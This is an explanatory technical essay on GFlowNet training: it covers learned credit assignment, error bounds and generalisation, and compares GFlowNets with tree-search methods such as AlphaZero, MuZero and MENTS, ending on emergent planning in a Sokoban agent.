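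Jang, Kim and Ahn (2024), in *Learning Energy Decompositions for Partial Inference in GFlowNets*, give an example in which partial scores carry no information. A builder adds objects of five kinds to a bag that holds nine, and only a bag with seven identical objects earns a high score. The partial score is the same for every bag until the seventh matching object goes in, even though a bag with six of a kind is more promising than a bag with two. Jang, Kim and Ahn also object that scoring an unfinished object can be impractical or impossible.

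### Learning how to divide the credit

LED-GFN replaces the designer's partial scores with learned ones. A second network assigns a credit φ to every step and is trained to make the credits along a route add up to the log reward of the finished object. (The paper works with energy, the negative of the log reward, so its signs are reversed.) The credits replace log r(t) − log r(s) in the forward-looking loss.

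Many sets of credits have the right total. One could give everything to the last step, which would bring back the original delay. Jang and colleagues therefore ignore a random selection of steps each time and minimise the average of

[log R(x) / T − (average credit of the steps that remain)]²

where T is the number of steps in the route. If both steps of a two-step route remain, their credits must average half of the log reward. If only one remains, its credit must equal half by itself. This spreads the credit as evenly as possible. Jang and colleagues ignored 10% of the steps at random on routes of fewer than ten steps and 20% on longer ones.

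The credit can't be perfectly even, because different objects share steps. Starting with a can lead to ab or ac, so the credit for that step settles at half the average log reward of the pairs that followed. With R(bc) = 50 and routes from a builder that chooses at random, the first-step credits are 0.87 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.32 for c. The table lists these credits as factors and shows the correct flows divided by them.

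| First item | Correct flow | Designer's factor | What remains | Learned factor | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| b | 29 | 2 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| c | 27 | 1 | 27 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

The learned factors rank b and c above a, and the remaining flows differ by a factor of only 2.8. The credit carries some foresight here because it reflects how objects turned out after each step, whereas the designer's score reflected only the item already added. However, the credit network needs finished objects to learn from, so the method can no longer train on incomplete routes alone.

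Jang and colleagues tested LED-GFN on five tasks with three random seeds each, mostly by counting the modes it found and averaging the 100 best scores. One task was a larger version of the bag problem, with seven kinds of object and room for 15. Adding partial scores to subtrajectory balance didn't improve results on that task, but adding learned credits did. On RNA sequences, partial scores made only a small difference and learned credits made a noticeable one. LED-GFN also did best on molecules.

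Partial scores are already ideal on the other two tasks, which were to choose 20 elements out of 30 and to find the largest group of nodes in a network with no two connected. LED-GFN did about as well as forward-looking training on both, so it lost little by having to learn partial scores that the designer could have supplied.

In the molecule experiments, partial scores no longer gave an improvement when Jang and colleagues compared methods by the number of calls to the scoring function. Forward-looking training calls it for every intermediate state, and building a molecule can take up to eight steps, while LED-GFN calls it only for finished molecules.

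Learned credits rarely add up to exactly the right total. Jang and colleagues show that putting the whole error into the flow of the finished object preserves the correct target. In their main experiments, they instead spread the error evenly over the steps of each route, which worked better on bags. This has a theoretical drawback, because routes that share a step can have different errors, which makes the conditions for that step conflict until the errors disappear.

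LED-GFN is also vulnerable to the missing constraint at finished objects. Its main author told da Silva and colleagues that his code for the set task, borrowed from Pan and colleagues, did not enforce the constraint, but that his other experiments were correct. Jang and colleagues also measured the error between their samples and the target distribution on bags and RNA sequences, and the error was smaller with LED-GFN than with either ordinary or forward-looking training.

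## How closely learned flows match the reward downstream

All three views describe the exact flow, but a trained network only estimates it. Suppose a network learns the correct flows for the toy case, with rewards of 8, 4 and 2, except that it estimates F(a) as 9 instead of 6. If the builder chooses its first step in proportion to the flows, it chooses a with probability 9/17 (53%) instead of 6/14 (43%).

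The finished pairs are much closer to their targets. The builder makes ab, ac and bc 59%, 29% and 12% of the time, compared with targets of 57%, 29% and 14%. The total variation distance, the share of probability on the wrong objects, is only 2.5%. Most of the first-step error cancels because the builder can also reach ab through b and ac through c. On a tree, none of it would cancel, and the full 10-point error would carry over to the finished objects.

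Flow errors do the most harm near the start, where the reward is furthest away. In a tree that splits in two at every state, with equal rewards at the end, overestimating one branch's flow by half misplaces 10% of all samples if the error is at the first split, but only 0.6% if it is at the fifth. *Analyzing GFlowNets* concludes more generally that a state's influence on accuracy depends on the reward of its descendants.

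### Where the errors come from

A GFlowNet largely produces its own training data. If the network gives a branch too little flow, the builder rarely visits that branch, so training rarely corrects the estimate.

Flow estimates are also trained to match other estimates, so a wrong flow can still satisfy detailed balance on some steps. If F(a) is 9, the total flow is 17 and the probability of stepping to a first is 9/17, the step from the start to a satisfies detailed balance. The error appears only in the steps out of a, where 9 × 2/3 = 6 flows toward ab but the flow consistent with the reward is 4.

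Under detailed balance, the network outputs flows and step probabilities separately, and the two can disagree. Suppose it estimates F(a) as 9 instead of 6 but still picks a with probability 6/14. The sampler is still exactly right at this point, because the builder follows the policy. The next check of the first step compares 14 × 6/14 = 6 with 9. The resulting update lowers F(a) but also raises the probability of a, so the policy becomes wrong too.

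Some errors remain however long training runs, because the network can't represent the correct flows. Hu and colleagues define a residual, the part of the imbalance that no small change to the parameters can reduce. It doesn't contribute to the loss gradient, so training can converge with the error still in place. A neural network can have a residual, although a table with a separate number for every quantity has none. For GFlowNets that build graphs using graph neural networks, da Silva and colleagues showed that the limits of those networks restrict which distributions the sampler can approximate. If the network can't distinguish two half-built graphs, it has to give them the same flow, even when they lead to different rewards.

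These errors can be large. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) cites a slope of 0.58 between log probability and log reward on the June 2021 molecule problem, where a correct sampler has a slope of 1. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward of another appears only 3.8 times as often. In the paper's own experiments on biochemical design, samplers kept producing too many low-reward objects, in some cases after tens of thousands of training rounds. The paper's changes to training improved efficiency by up to ten times, and included replaying high-reward objects more often and giving the network each possible next state as an input.

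### What a low loss guarantees

In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) proved bounds that apply when the mismatch is small everywhere. The mismatch here is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of a balance condition, and the loss is its square.

Suppose the trajectory balance mismatch is at most c in either direction on every route. Then Z times each route's probability is within a factor of e^c of its target. Summing over all routes shows that Z is also within a factor of e^c of the correct total. Each route's probability is therefore within a factor of e^(2c) of its correct value, and the total variation distance is at most 1 − e^(−2c), however long the routes are. Under detailed balance or flow matching, a mismatch of c can occur at every step, so the bound weakens to 1 − e^(−2Lc) for routes of up to L steps.

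With c = 0.1, the trajectory balance bound is 18%. The detailed balance bound is 80% for an eight-step molecule and nearly 100% for a 60-letter string. These are worst cases, and real errors can be far smaller. In the toy case, when F(a) is 9, the two bounds are 34% and 80%, but the actual distance is 2.5%.

Nobody can check every route in a large graph, so a bound based on the average loss would be more useful. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proved one for the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions between the learned and correct distributions of finished objects:

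symmetric KL ≤ C × √(coverage ratio × average squared mismatch)

C is the total absolute difference between how often the builder takes each route and how often it should. For detailed balance, the sum runs over steps instead of routes, and for flow matching it runs over states. Each route, step or state has a share of the total difference and a share of the training samples. The coverage ratio is the highest ratio of the first share to the second.

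| Loss | Distance bound if every mismatch is at most c (Lei and colleagues) | Largest possible C (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1 − e^(−2c) | 2 |
| Detailed balance | 1 − e^(−2Lc) | expected steps on a built route plus expected steps on a correct one |
| Flow matching | 1 − e^(−2Lc) | the same sum, counting states |

Graph size doesn't appear in either formula, but it matters because a fixed number of samples covers less of a larger graph. The earlier change in R(bc) from 0.002 to 50 shows how much coverage can matter. The average squared mismatch was only 0.017, but the coverage ratio was about 3,000. With C at 1.6, the bound on the symmetric KL is 11.5, and the actual value is 8.2. The bound is fairly tight here, but computing the coverage ratio requires already knowing the correct distribution.

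Hu and colleagues also proved that the expected symmetric KL shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of updates, down to a floor set by the residual. The result requires good coverage and several smoothness conditions that they acknowledge still need checking for neural networks. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) had earlier analyzed convergence and noisy rewards, but for losses that differ from the squared-logarithm losses used in practice.

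The loss can also be high when the sampler is almost correct. Lei and colleagues consider a tree with 59,049 finished objects, all with a reward of 1 except one, whose reward starts at 0.001 and then rises to 1. After the rise, the loss on the route to that object jumps to about 48, although the sampler is wrong by less than 0.002%.

### One corner in sixteen

Lei and colleagues also compared training methods on four-dimensional grids with high rewards near the 16 corners. They drew 100,000 samples from each trained policy and summed the absolute differences between the sampled and correct frequencies, which gives twice the total variation distance. The last row shows the error expected from a perfect sampler, calculated from the reward formula. This error is not zero because 100,000 samples are few for so many cells.

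| Method | 16 positions per side | 32 positions per side |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1.42 | 1.875 |
| Flow matching | 0.85 | 1.875 |
| Detailed balance | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Perfect sampler | about 0.2 | about 0.6 |

On the larger grid, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance were close to perfect. Trajectory balance and flow matching scored 1.875 in all five runs, exactly what a sampler would score if it reproduced one corner correctly and never visited the other 15. Lei and colleagues report that both methods rarely sampled from more than one cluster of rewards on this grid and had fewer loss spikes as a result. The loss spiked less often because the samplers had stopped reaching the rewards they were missing.

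Trajectory balance has the better theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee applies only when the mismatch is small on every route, including routes that training never samples. A version of detailed balance that weights states by their influence did worst, at 1.88 and 1.93, although *Analyzing GFlowNets* reported faster convergence with such a loss.

To catch missing regions, Lei and colleagues test routes from both ends. They let the builder produce n routes and draw another m backward from correctly distributed finished objects. If every mismatch is at most c, then with confidence 1 − 2α the total variation distance is at most

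e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With 1,000 routes of each kind, 95% confidence and c = 0.05, the bound is 11%, regardless of the graph's size. Correctly distributed objects are hard to obtain, and the GFlowNet was meant to generate them. In large problems, the objects are instead drawn from the best found so far, and the guarantee covers only those.

Their training method temporarily adds the same amount to both sides of a badly mismatched condition, which limits the loss. On RNA sequences of 14 letters, the final policy found 704 of 8,967 high-reward sequences in 100,000 samples, compared with 592 for trajectory balance. Finding a sequence during training evidently doesn't ensure that the final policy will generate it again. A rival method that steers exploration toward high-loss regions found more high-reward sequences during training (5,397 against 3,483), but its final policy produced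 only 605.

### Evaluating a policy from partial routes

When a balance condition fails, the flow estimate may be wrong, or the policy, or both. Niu and colleagues separate the two by holding the policy still while they train a second network, V, to evaluate it. For every stretch of a route, from sᵢ to sⱼ, they require

V(sᵢ) + log(forward probabilities) = V(sⱼ) + log(backward probabilities)

on average over the routes that the policy builds, with V(x) = log R(x) at finished objects. They proved that the solution has the same form at every state as the value that Tiapkin and colleagues derived for the start:

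V(s) = log F(s) − KL(the policy's continuations from s ‖ the correct ones)

V therefore cannot exceed the log of the exact flow, and the shortfall measures how badly the policy acts from s onward. For the toy builder that chooses evenly between b and c at state a, the shortfall at a is 0.06. The policy then moves in the direction indicated by V, and the cycle repeats. The usual temporal-difference method corrects V(s) using only what happens after s, but this method also uses parts of trajectories that end at s.

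Niu and colleagues measured the total variation distance exactly on three grids, with five runs per method. On the 256 × 256 grid, the new evaluator made training faster and steadier than the temporal-difference one, and both finished ahead of subtrajectory balance. On the 128 × 128 × 128 grid, it also learned faster, but all methods ended about equally accurate. On the 64 × 64 × 64 grid, the two evaluators performed nearly the same. The new evaluator took longer to run on all three grids, for example 77 minutes instead of 63 on the 64 × 64 × 64 grid.

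They also sampled causal graphs over 5, 10 and 15 variables, for which there are about 29,000, 4 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^35 possible graphs, respectively. On the smallest problem, where they could compute the error exactly, the new evaluator produced the most accurate sampler. On the two larger problems, they compared probabilities with rewards in 32 random batches of 128 graphs. Only the two methods with a separate evaluator matched the rewards well, and the method with the new evaluator found graphs with the highest average reward. Adding a local search for high-reward objects raised that average further, but made the distribution less accurate on the smallest problem and on three of four sequence datasets.

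V is trained on routes the policy builds, so it can't reveal a region the policy never enters. For the sampler stuck in one corner of 16, the KL term at the start is log 16, or about 2.77, so V(start) is that far below log Z. But nobody knows the true Z of a large problem, so the shortfall looks like a smaller total reward.

### States that training never showed

Researchers can test whether a network's flows reflect downstream reward beyond the trajectories it trained on by hiding part of the state space during training. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, did this with all 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours, a space small enough to compute every flow and probability exactly. They picked graphs with at least six nodes and hid each one along with every graph that could be built from it. Picking about 35 graphs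 hid 10% of the space.

In the first experiment, a network learned to copy the correct flows or the correct policy on visible states, without any GFlowNet training, and then sampled from the whole space. On most measures, it came at least as close to the correct distribution as a GFlowNet that could visit every state. Correct flows are therefore regular enough for a network to extend to unfamiliar states. However, the flow of a visible state includes the rewards of any hidden graphs below it, which made the test easier.

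The second experiment did not have this leak. Its networks were trained with ordinary GFlowNet losses on routes to visible graphs, which were sampled uniformly. The table gives the rank correlation between probability and reward on hidden graphs. The harder reward depends on groups of fully connected nodes, and the easier one depends only on the number of nodes of each colour.

| Training | Hard reward, all hidden graphs | Hard reward, best 100 | Easy reward, all hidden graphs | Easy reward, best 100 |
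|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reward directly | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Copying the correct policy | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Flow matching | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The GFlowNets clearly learned something about graphs they had never seen, and on the hard reward they did nearly as well as a network trained only to predict rewards. They were much less reliable at ranking the best graphs. As Atanackovic and Bengio point out, a good ranking also doesn't show that the hidden graphs receive the right total probability, and a flow has to get that total right when the builder chooses between branches.

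In a further test, Atanackovic and Bengio examined whether networks learn what lies downstream or just memorise. Networks can fit random labels, but their training error typically stays flat for a while before it falls. They trained networks on the correct policy, on random numbers, and on the correct policy for rewards shuffled among the graphs. The error fell immediately for the correct policy and plateaued for the random numbers. For the shuffled rewards, it fell slowly at first and then faster, without a plateau.

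Shuffling removes any pattern in the rewards but leaves the routes intact. A state with many descendants still tends to have a high flow, because its flow adds up many rewards. The network seems to have learned this structure as well as the pattern in the rewards. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment measured how quickly networks fit their training data rather than how well they handled hidden states.

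A trained GFlowNet looks ahead only as far as its estimates generalise, and a low loss on visited routes doesn't measure how far that is. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) later designed harder tests in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, with states that the builder can reach only by routes longer than any in training. They also linked generalisation to stability under small changes in the reward. However, Hu and colleagues note that the proof assumes a perfectly minimised loss and that the experiments don't establish that extrapolation works in general.

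da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, proved bounds in which generalisation gets worse as the state space grows. Their remedy is to train several GFlowNets on separate parts of the graph and then another one to divide the flow among the parts. This covered more high-reward regions and matched the target better than training a single network.

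Atanackovic and Bengio also found that, on the two harder graph tasks, some networks trained on a fixed set of objects sampled very badly but still implied reasonable rewards for hidden graphs. The implied reward for a graph s is F(s) multiplied by the probability of stopping there. They take this as a sign that the networks had learned something useful in F(s) despite the poor policy. But the product can be right when both factors are wrong. If F(s) is twice its correct value and the stopping probability is half what it should be, the implied reward is exactly correct, while the estimate of the flow continuing beyond s is more than twice its correct value.

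## How reading a flow differs from searching ahead

A GFlowNet that stores a flow of 9 for *a* instead of the correct 6 will start with *a* too often until more training corrects the estimate. A program that searches can check such an estimate before it acts by generating possible next states and evaluating them. The best-known programs of this kind play board games.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero do before a move

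AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, along with a value that estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

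AlphaZero could simply play the most probable move. Instead, it runs hundreds of simulations from the current position and stores the results in a tree. Each simulation has four parts:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree, preferring those with a high average value, a high network probability and few visits so far.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it uses the rules of the game to generate a new position.
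3. The network estimates the value of that position.
4. The program adds this estimate to the average for every move on the path.

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and then picks a move with probability proportional to its number of visits. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

Older chess programs pass back the best value for whichever side is to move, not an average. One of them, Stockfish, examined about 70 million positions per second to AlphaZero's 80,000, but won none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out when averaged, whereas a maximum passes the largest error up to the current position.

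MuZero searches in much the same way, but without using the game's rules inside the search tree. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained one network to turn the current board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. The hidden states don't have to correspond to real boards, as long as the predictions are accurate.

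To decide where to look next, MuZero gives each move a score, which is roughly

average value + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. Suppose N is 100. A move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 20% and 10 visits scores 0.73. An untried move with a probability of 10% scores 1.25, so the next simulation tries it.

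MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games with 800 simulations per move, and set a new record across 57 Atari games with 50 per move. Both programs also learn from their searches by training the network to predict the move probabilities that the search produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

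### What a plain GFlowNet leaves out

A GFlowNet is in a better position to search than MuZero because it has an exact model of its own building steps. Adding b to a always gives ab, and the designers specified the whole graph in advance. But a plain GFlowNet normally uses this model only to carry out the step it has chosen. It doesn't unroll the model to generate and compare later states.

| System | Model of transitions | Unrolls it to choose? | Evaluations per choice | What it passes back | How it chooses |
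|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Exact rules | Yes | 70 million a second | Maximum, or minimum on the opponent's turn | Picks the best |
| AlphaZero | Exact rules | Yes | 800 in training | Mean | Picks the most visited in matches |
| MuZero | Learned | Yes | 800 in board games, 50 in Atari | Mean | Samples by number of visits |
| Plain GFlowNet | Exact building steps | No | 1 | Nothing | Samples |
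| GFlowNet with soft tree search | Exact building steps | Yes | At most 4 to 16 on grids | Log-sum-exp | Samples |

In the earlier example with two doors, the values a search gives the doors depend heavily on what it passes back. The left door leads to 100 rewards of 1 and the right door to a single reward of 100. A search that passes back the maximum or the mean gives the left door 1 and the right door 100, while one that passes back the log-sum-exp gives both doors log 100.

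The maximum and the mean differ mainly while a search is still trying poor options. At state a in the toy case, ab is worth 8 and ac is worth 4. If a search visits each once, the mean is 6. If nine in ten visits go to ab, the mean is 7.6, and it gets closer to 8 as that share grows.

Some GFlowNets do look one step ahead. If the network outputs only the flow of a state, the builder has to generate every possible next state and evaluate each one before it can choose. This meets the definition of search, though only at a depth of one. On a tree, the builder moves from s to t with probability F(t)/F(s). Another network could output the same probabilities in one pass from s, so whether a GFlowNet counts as searching can depend on which outputs its programmer chose.

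A network can play a game the size of Connect-4 well by reading stored flows, without a tree search. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes "adversarial flow networks", whose flows add up over a player's own moves and average over the opponent's. The network chooses each move in a single pass. In Connect-4, it won almost every game against an open-source version of AlphaZero (not DeepMind's own program) and had a rating about 800 Elo points higher. After three hours of training on one graphics card, it chose an optimal move in more than 80% of positions. Jiralerspong and colleagues caution that the two training methods are hard to compare directly.

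Adding up flows caused trouble at first. A win earned a reward of e^λ, a draw 1 and a loss e^(−λ), and the network sometimes chose a move with more possible continuations over an immediate win. Suppose λ is 10 and one move wins at once, while another leads, after the opponent's reply, to a position with three winning moves and four drawing ones. The second move has about three times the flow of the first, so the network takes the immediate win only about a quarter of the time.

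The fix was to divide each reward by the number of options the player had at each turn leading to it. This turns the sum over the player's own moves into an average, and the player now takes the immediate win 70% of the time. A search that passed back the maximum would have scored both moves equally, as certain wins.

### A tree search that passes back flows

In *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced the mean in tree search with the softened maximum used in soft reinforcement learning. They wanted to find the single best move, and they proved that the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially as the search continues.

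*Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* adapts this method, called MENTS, to a different goal, which is to get the probabilities of all the next steps right. The log flow is already a soft value, so the method needs few changes. A Q-network trained with the per-step tolls supplies an estimate of the log flow along each edge. At every building step, the search then repeats three operations:

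1. Selection: starting from the current state, the search samples a path to the edge of the tree. It usually takes each step with probability proportional to exp(Q), using the tree's latest estimates, but occasionally takes a random step.
2. Expansion: it adds every state that is one step further on, and one pass through the network gives the first estimates for those steps.
3. Backup: it goes back along the path and recalculates the estimate for each step.

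The backup formula for a step from s to t is

Q(s, t) = log P_B(s | t) + log Σᵤ exp Q(t, u)

where u runs over the states one step beyond t. In terms of flow, this says that F(s → t) is P_B(s | t) times the total flow out of t. When the search ends, the builder samples its next step with probability proportional to exp(Q) at the current state. It keeps the part of the tree below the state it moves to and starts again from there.

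Suppose the network estimates the flows from the start to a, b and c as 9, 5 and 3, and all its other estimates are correct. Without search, the builder starts with a 53% of the time. The first round of search copies these three estimates into the tree. If the second round goes to a, the network estimates a flow of 4 for the step to ab and 2 for the step to ac. The backup then replaces 9 with 1 × (4 + 2) = 6. The factor is 1 because a can be reached only from the start. The chance of starting with a falls to 6/14, or 43%, which is correct.

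One expansion corrected the estimate without any training, but only because the estimates below a were better than the estimate for a. If the network had estimated the two lower flows at 6 and 3, the backup would have returned 9 again. If its estimate for a had been correct but its estimate for the step to ab had been 7, the search would have raised a correct 6 to an incorrect 9. Training compares the last step of a route directly with the reward, so estimates near the end are usually more accurate, which is why search tends to help.

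The search in this paper used only the network, the backward policy and the graph, and never the reward. When it reached a finished object, it could have replaced the network's estimate with the real reward, but the experiments left this out because rewards may be hard to evaluate or unavailable when a user draws samples.

That omission matters in the earlier test, where R(bc) rises from 2 to 50 after training. A search without rewards combines the old estimates, so it still builds bc 14% of the time. A search with rewards could correct the first choice in as few as five rounds. It would expand the start, b and c, then visit bc once from b and once from c. Each visit replaces an estimate of 1 with ½ × 50 = 25, so the flow becomes 4 + 25 = 29 for b and 2 + 25 = 27 for c. The builder would then choose its first item in the correct ratio of 6:29:27, without retraining.

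### Where the search helped

The first experiments used four-dimensional versions of the grids described earlier. Error was the total absolute difference between the correct probabilities and the frequencies in 200,000 samples. One version used search only during sampling, another only to produce training targets, and a third for both. All three approached the correct distribution after fewer training routes than the plain Q-network did. Using search for both worked best, and more rounds of search helped.

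Search also takes time. The table gives the number of batches of 16 routes that each method processed per second on the grids.

| Method | Training | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Subtrajectory balance | 8.5 | 35.6 |
| Q-network without search | 20.5 | 35.8 |
| With up to 4 rounds of search | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| With up to 8 rounds | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| With up to 16 rounds | 5.3 | 6.3 |

With 16 rounds, sampling is almost six times slower. Training with four rounds, however, still ran faster than subtrajectory balance and converged better.

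The second task was the bit-string problem, with up to 2 × 10^22 states and 256 possible steps. The paper used search only during sampling and measured the rank correlation between the strings' probabilities and their rewards. Search improved the correlation in all four settings, though only slightly in some, and the correlation kept rising with more rounds. The Q-network with search beat subtrajectory balance in three of the four settings.

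The version that used search only for training targets is especially informative because its builder ran without search afterwards. With search, the target for each estimate can come from several steps ahead instead of one. In the earlier example of four-letter strings, if the search explores the whole route, updating the first choice takes two training passes instead of four. The first pass corrects the last step, and the second corrects all the earlier ones. After training, the network gives the improved estimates in a single forward pass.

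MuZero shows a similar pattern. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
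|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search after training added little on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and one of the control tasks.

### Searches that change the target

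When the estimates are exact, MENTS leaves a GFlowNet's probabilities unchanged because the correct flows already satisfy the backup formula. Other kinds of search can change them. In *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately give up sampling in proportion to reward so that their method, PLUS, can find high-reward objects sooner.

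PLUS uses real rewards. From each state, it runs simulations that continue to a finished object, and it records the average reward Q that followed each possible step. It then rescales these averages into probabilities p_Q, with the worst option getting almost none, and samples its next step from the mixture

(1 − α) × P_F + α × p_Q

In the toy case, this shifts the distribution even when every estimate is exact. Suppose the forward policy is correct and Q is exactly the average reward that policy collects from each state. For a, b and c, the averages are 6.67, 6.8 and 3.33. With α at 0.2, the builder starts with c 17% of the time instead of 21%. It also favors the better pair at the second step. As a result, it produces ab, ac and bc 65%, 24% and 11% of the time, instead of the correct 57%, 29% and 14%. This error comes from the mixing, so more simulations would not remove it.

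The forward policy inside PLUS could still learn the correct distribution, since trajectory balance can train on routes that another policy chose. But PLUS samples objects from the mixture, and on a four-dimensional grid their distribution was further from the target than an ordinary GFlowNet's. PLUS did explore faster, finding eight of the 16 high-reward regions after about 10,000 state visits, compared with 15,000 for trajectory balance.

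The advantage was larger on molecules. The table shows how many states each method visited before the average reward of its 100 best molecules passed each threshold.

| Method | Above 7.0 | Above 7.5 | Above 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 2,824 | 6,425 | 12,816 |
| QGFN | 2,000 | 2,800 | 10,800 |
| PLUS | 644 | 964 | 5,204 |

Greedier sampling helped only up to a point. At 40,000 steps, PLUS had found 459 molecules with rewards above 8 with α at 0.2, compared with 105 at 0 and 101 at 0.6. Its molecules were about 5% more similar to one another than those of QGFN, Lau and colleagues' method, which adds action values to a GFlowNet.

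A search can use real rewards without distorting the distribution. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other sample through many small steps. Each round extends a path to a finished sample, scores that sample and passes the result back along the path with a log-sum-exp, leaving the pretrained model unchanged. Jain and colleagues proved that, as the number of rounds grows without limit, the samples follow the model's original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A second version, designed to find one excellent sample, uses the same backup but always follows the most promising branch, with a bonus for rarely tried branches.

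They also compare their tree search with GFlowNets. Both methods have the same target distribution, and on a tree they satisfy the same equation for soft values. A GFlowNet learns the solution for one reward and then samples with little computation, which is amortised optimisation. The tree search optimises directly, estimating the solution again for each new reward.

### What the gains say about the network

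A GFlowNet that improves with search may already have been looking ahead without it. In the toy case, the network's estimate of 9 for item a is too high, but the network still ranks the three items in the right order, which it could only have learned from the rewards of finished pairs. Search makes the estimates more accurate, which shows that the stored lookahead was incomplete.

MuZero's results also count against the inference. On Atari, it performed well even when it chose actions using only the policy network, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the benefits of search during training. More simulations improved its play slightly, up to about 100 per choice. In Go, the trained program kept playing better with longer searches, up to 100 times the length used in training. How much search helps therefore depends on how much error remains in the network's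 estimates, which varies from task to task.

The GFlowNet experiments give a more direct reason. The search had no access to rewards, so it could only combine the information about them that training had already stored in the network's estimates for later steps. Those estimates need not have reflected distant rewards, since some of the gain may have come from searches near the end of a route. But if the network had held no information about rewards, the search would have had none to use.

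If a search leaves a network's estimates unchanged, that doesn't show that the network has accounted for the rewards either. Suppose a network ignores the actual rewards and estimates flows as if every pair in the toy case had a reward of 1. It estimates the flow of each single item as 1 and the flow of each second step as ½. A search that doesn't use the rewards adds ½ and ½, gets 1, and changes nothing, because the estimates are consistent with each other.

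Search can even make a well-trained system worse. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that expanded every option, performance fell sharply, even with an exact simulator. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent did much worse with five steps of this search than with its policy alone. The researchers suggest that the value estimates were poor for actions the policy seldom chose, and that the exhaustive search relied on these as much as on the good estimates. A GFlowNet has the same weakness in branches that training rarely visited, so searching there may spread errors instead of correcting them.

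## Whether a trained network could search internally

A trained GFlowNet might carry out something like a search within a single forward pass. Unlike tree search added by a programmer, this would not be visible in the code. Training neither requires it nor rules it out. Balance conditions compare the network's outputs with each other and with the reward, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss however they compute them.

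### Two ways to get the same flow

In the three-item toy case, the correct flow of a is 6. A conditional GFlowNet trained on thousands of other sets of factors could compute this from the inputs 4, 2 and 1 by representing the pairs ab and ac, working out their rewards of 8 and 4, halving each and adding the halves. It could also use a shortcut and multiply a's factor by half the sum of the others, which gives 4 × (2 + 1)/2 = 6. The shortcut also gives the correct flows for b and c, and for the items in any other set of factors, without representing a finished pair.

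A network that works through the pairs simulates continuations internally, while one that uses the shortcut has learned a summary of them. Researchers often examine networks with probes, small models trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A probe for the flow of a would succeed on both networks, because training taught both to represent that flow. Trajectory balance doesn't train state flows, so finding one in a network trained that way would be more of a discovery, but it would still be a single number that either method could have produced.

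The two methods can disagree in unfamiliar cases. If a new rule makes ab worthless, the shortcut still gives 6 as the flow through a, but a network that works through the pairs could leave out ab and get 2. Unfamiliar cases are common in practice because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a GFlowNet can train on only a tiny fraction of the possible objects.

Developers can also train for lookahead directly. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a language model fed its internal states back in as inputs several times before choosing certain tokens. Training compared the state from each pass with the actual token that many places later. The model solved 35.5% of 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles. An ordinary model and a model with extra blank tokens to compute on each solved 12.5%, so extra computation alone did not help. Standard GFlowNet losses have no term like this, so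 an internal search would have to emerge because it made the flows or the policy more accurate.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Something similar has emerged in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 900,000 levels without giving it a component for predicting the next board. The agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

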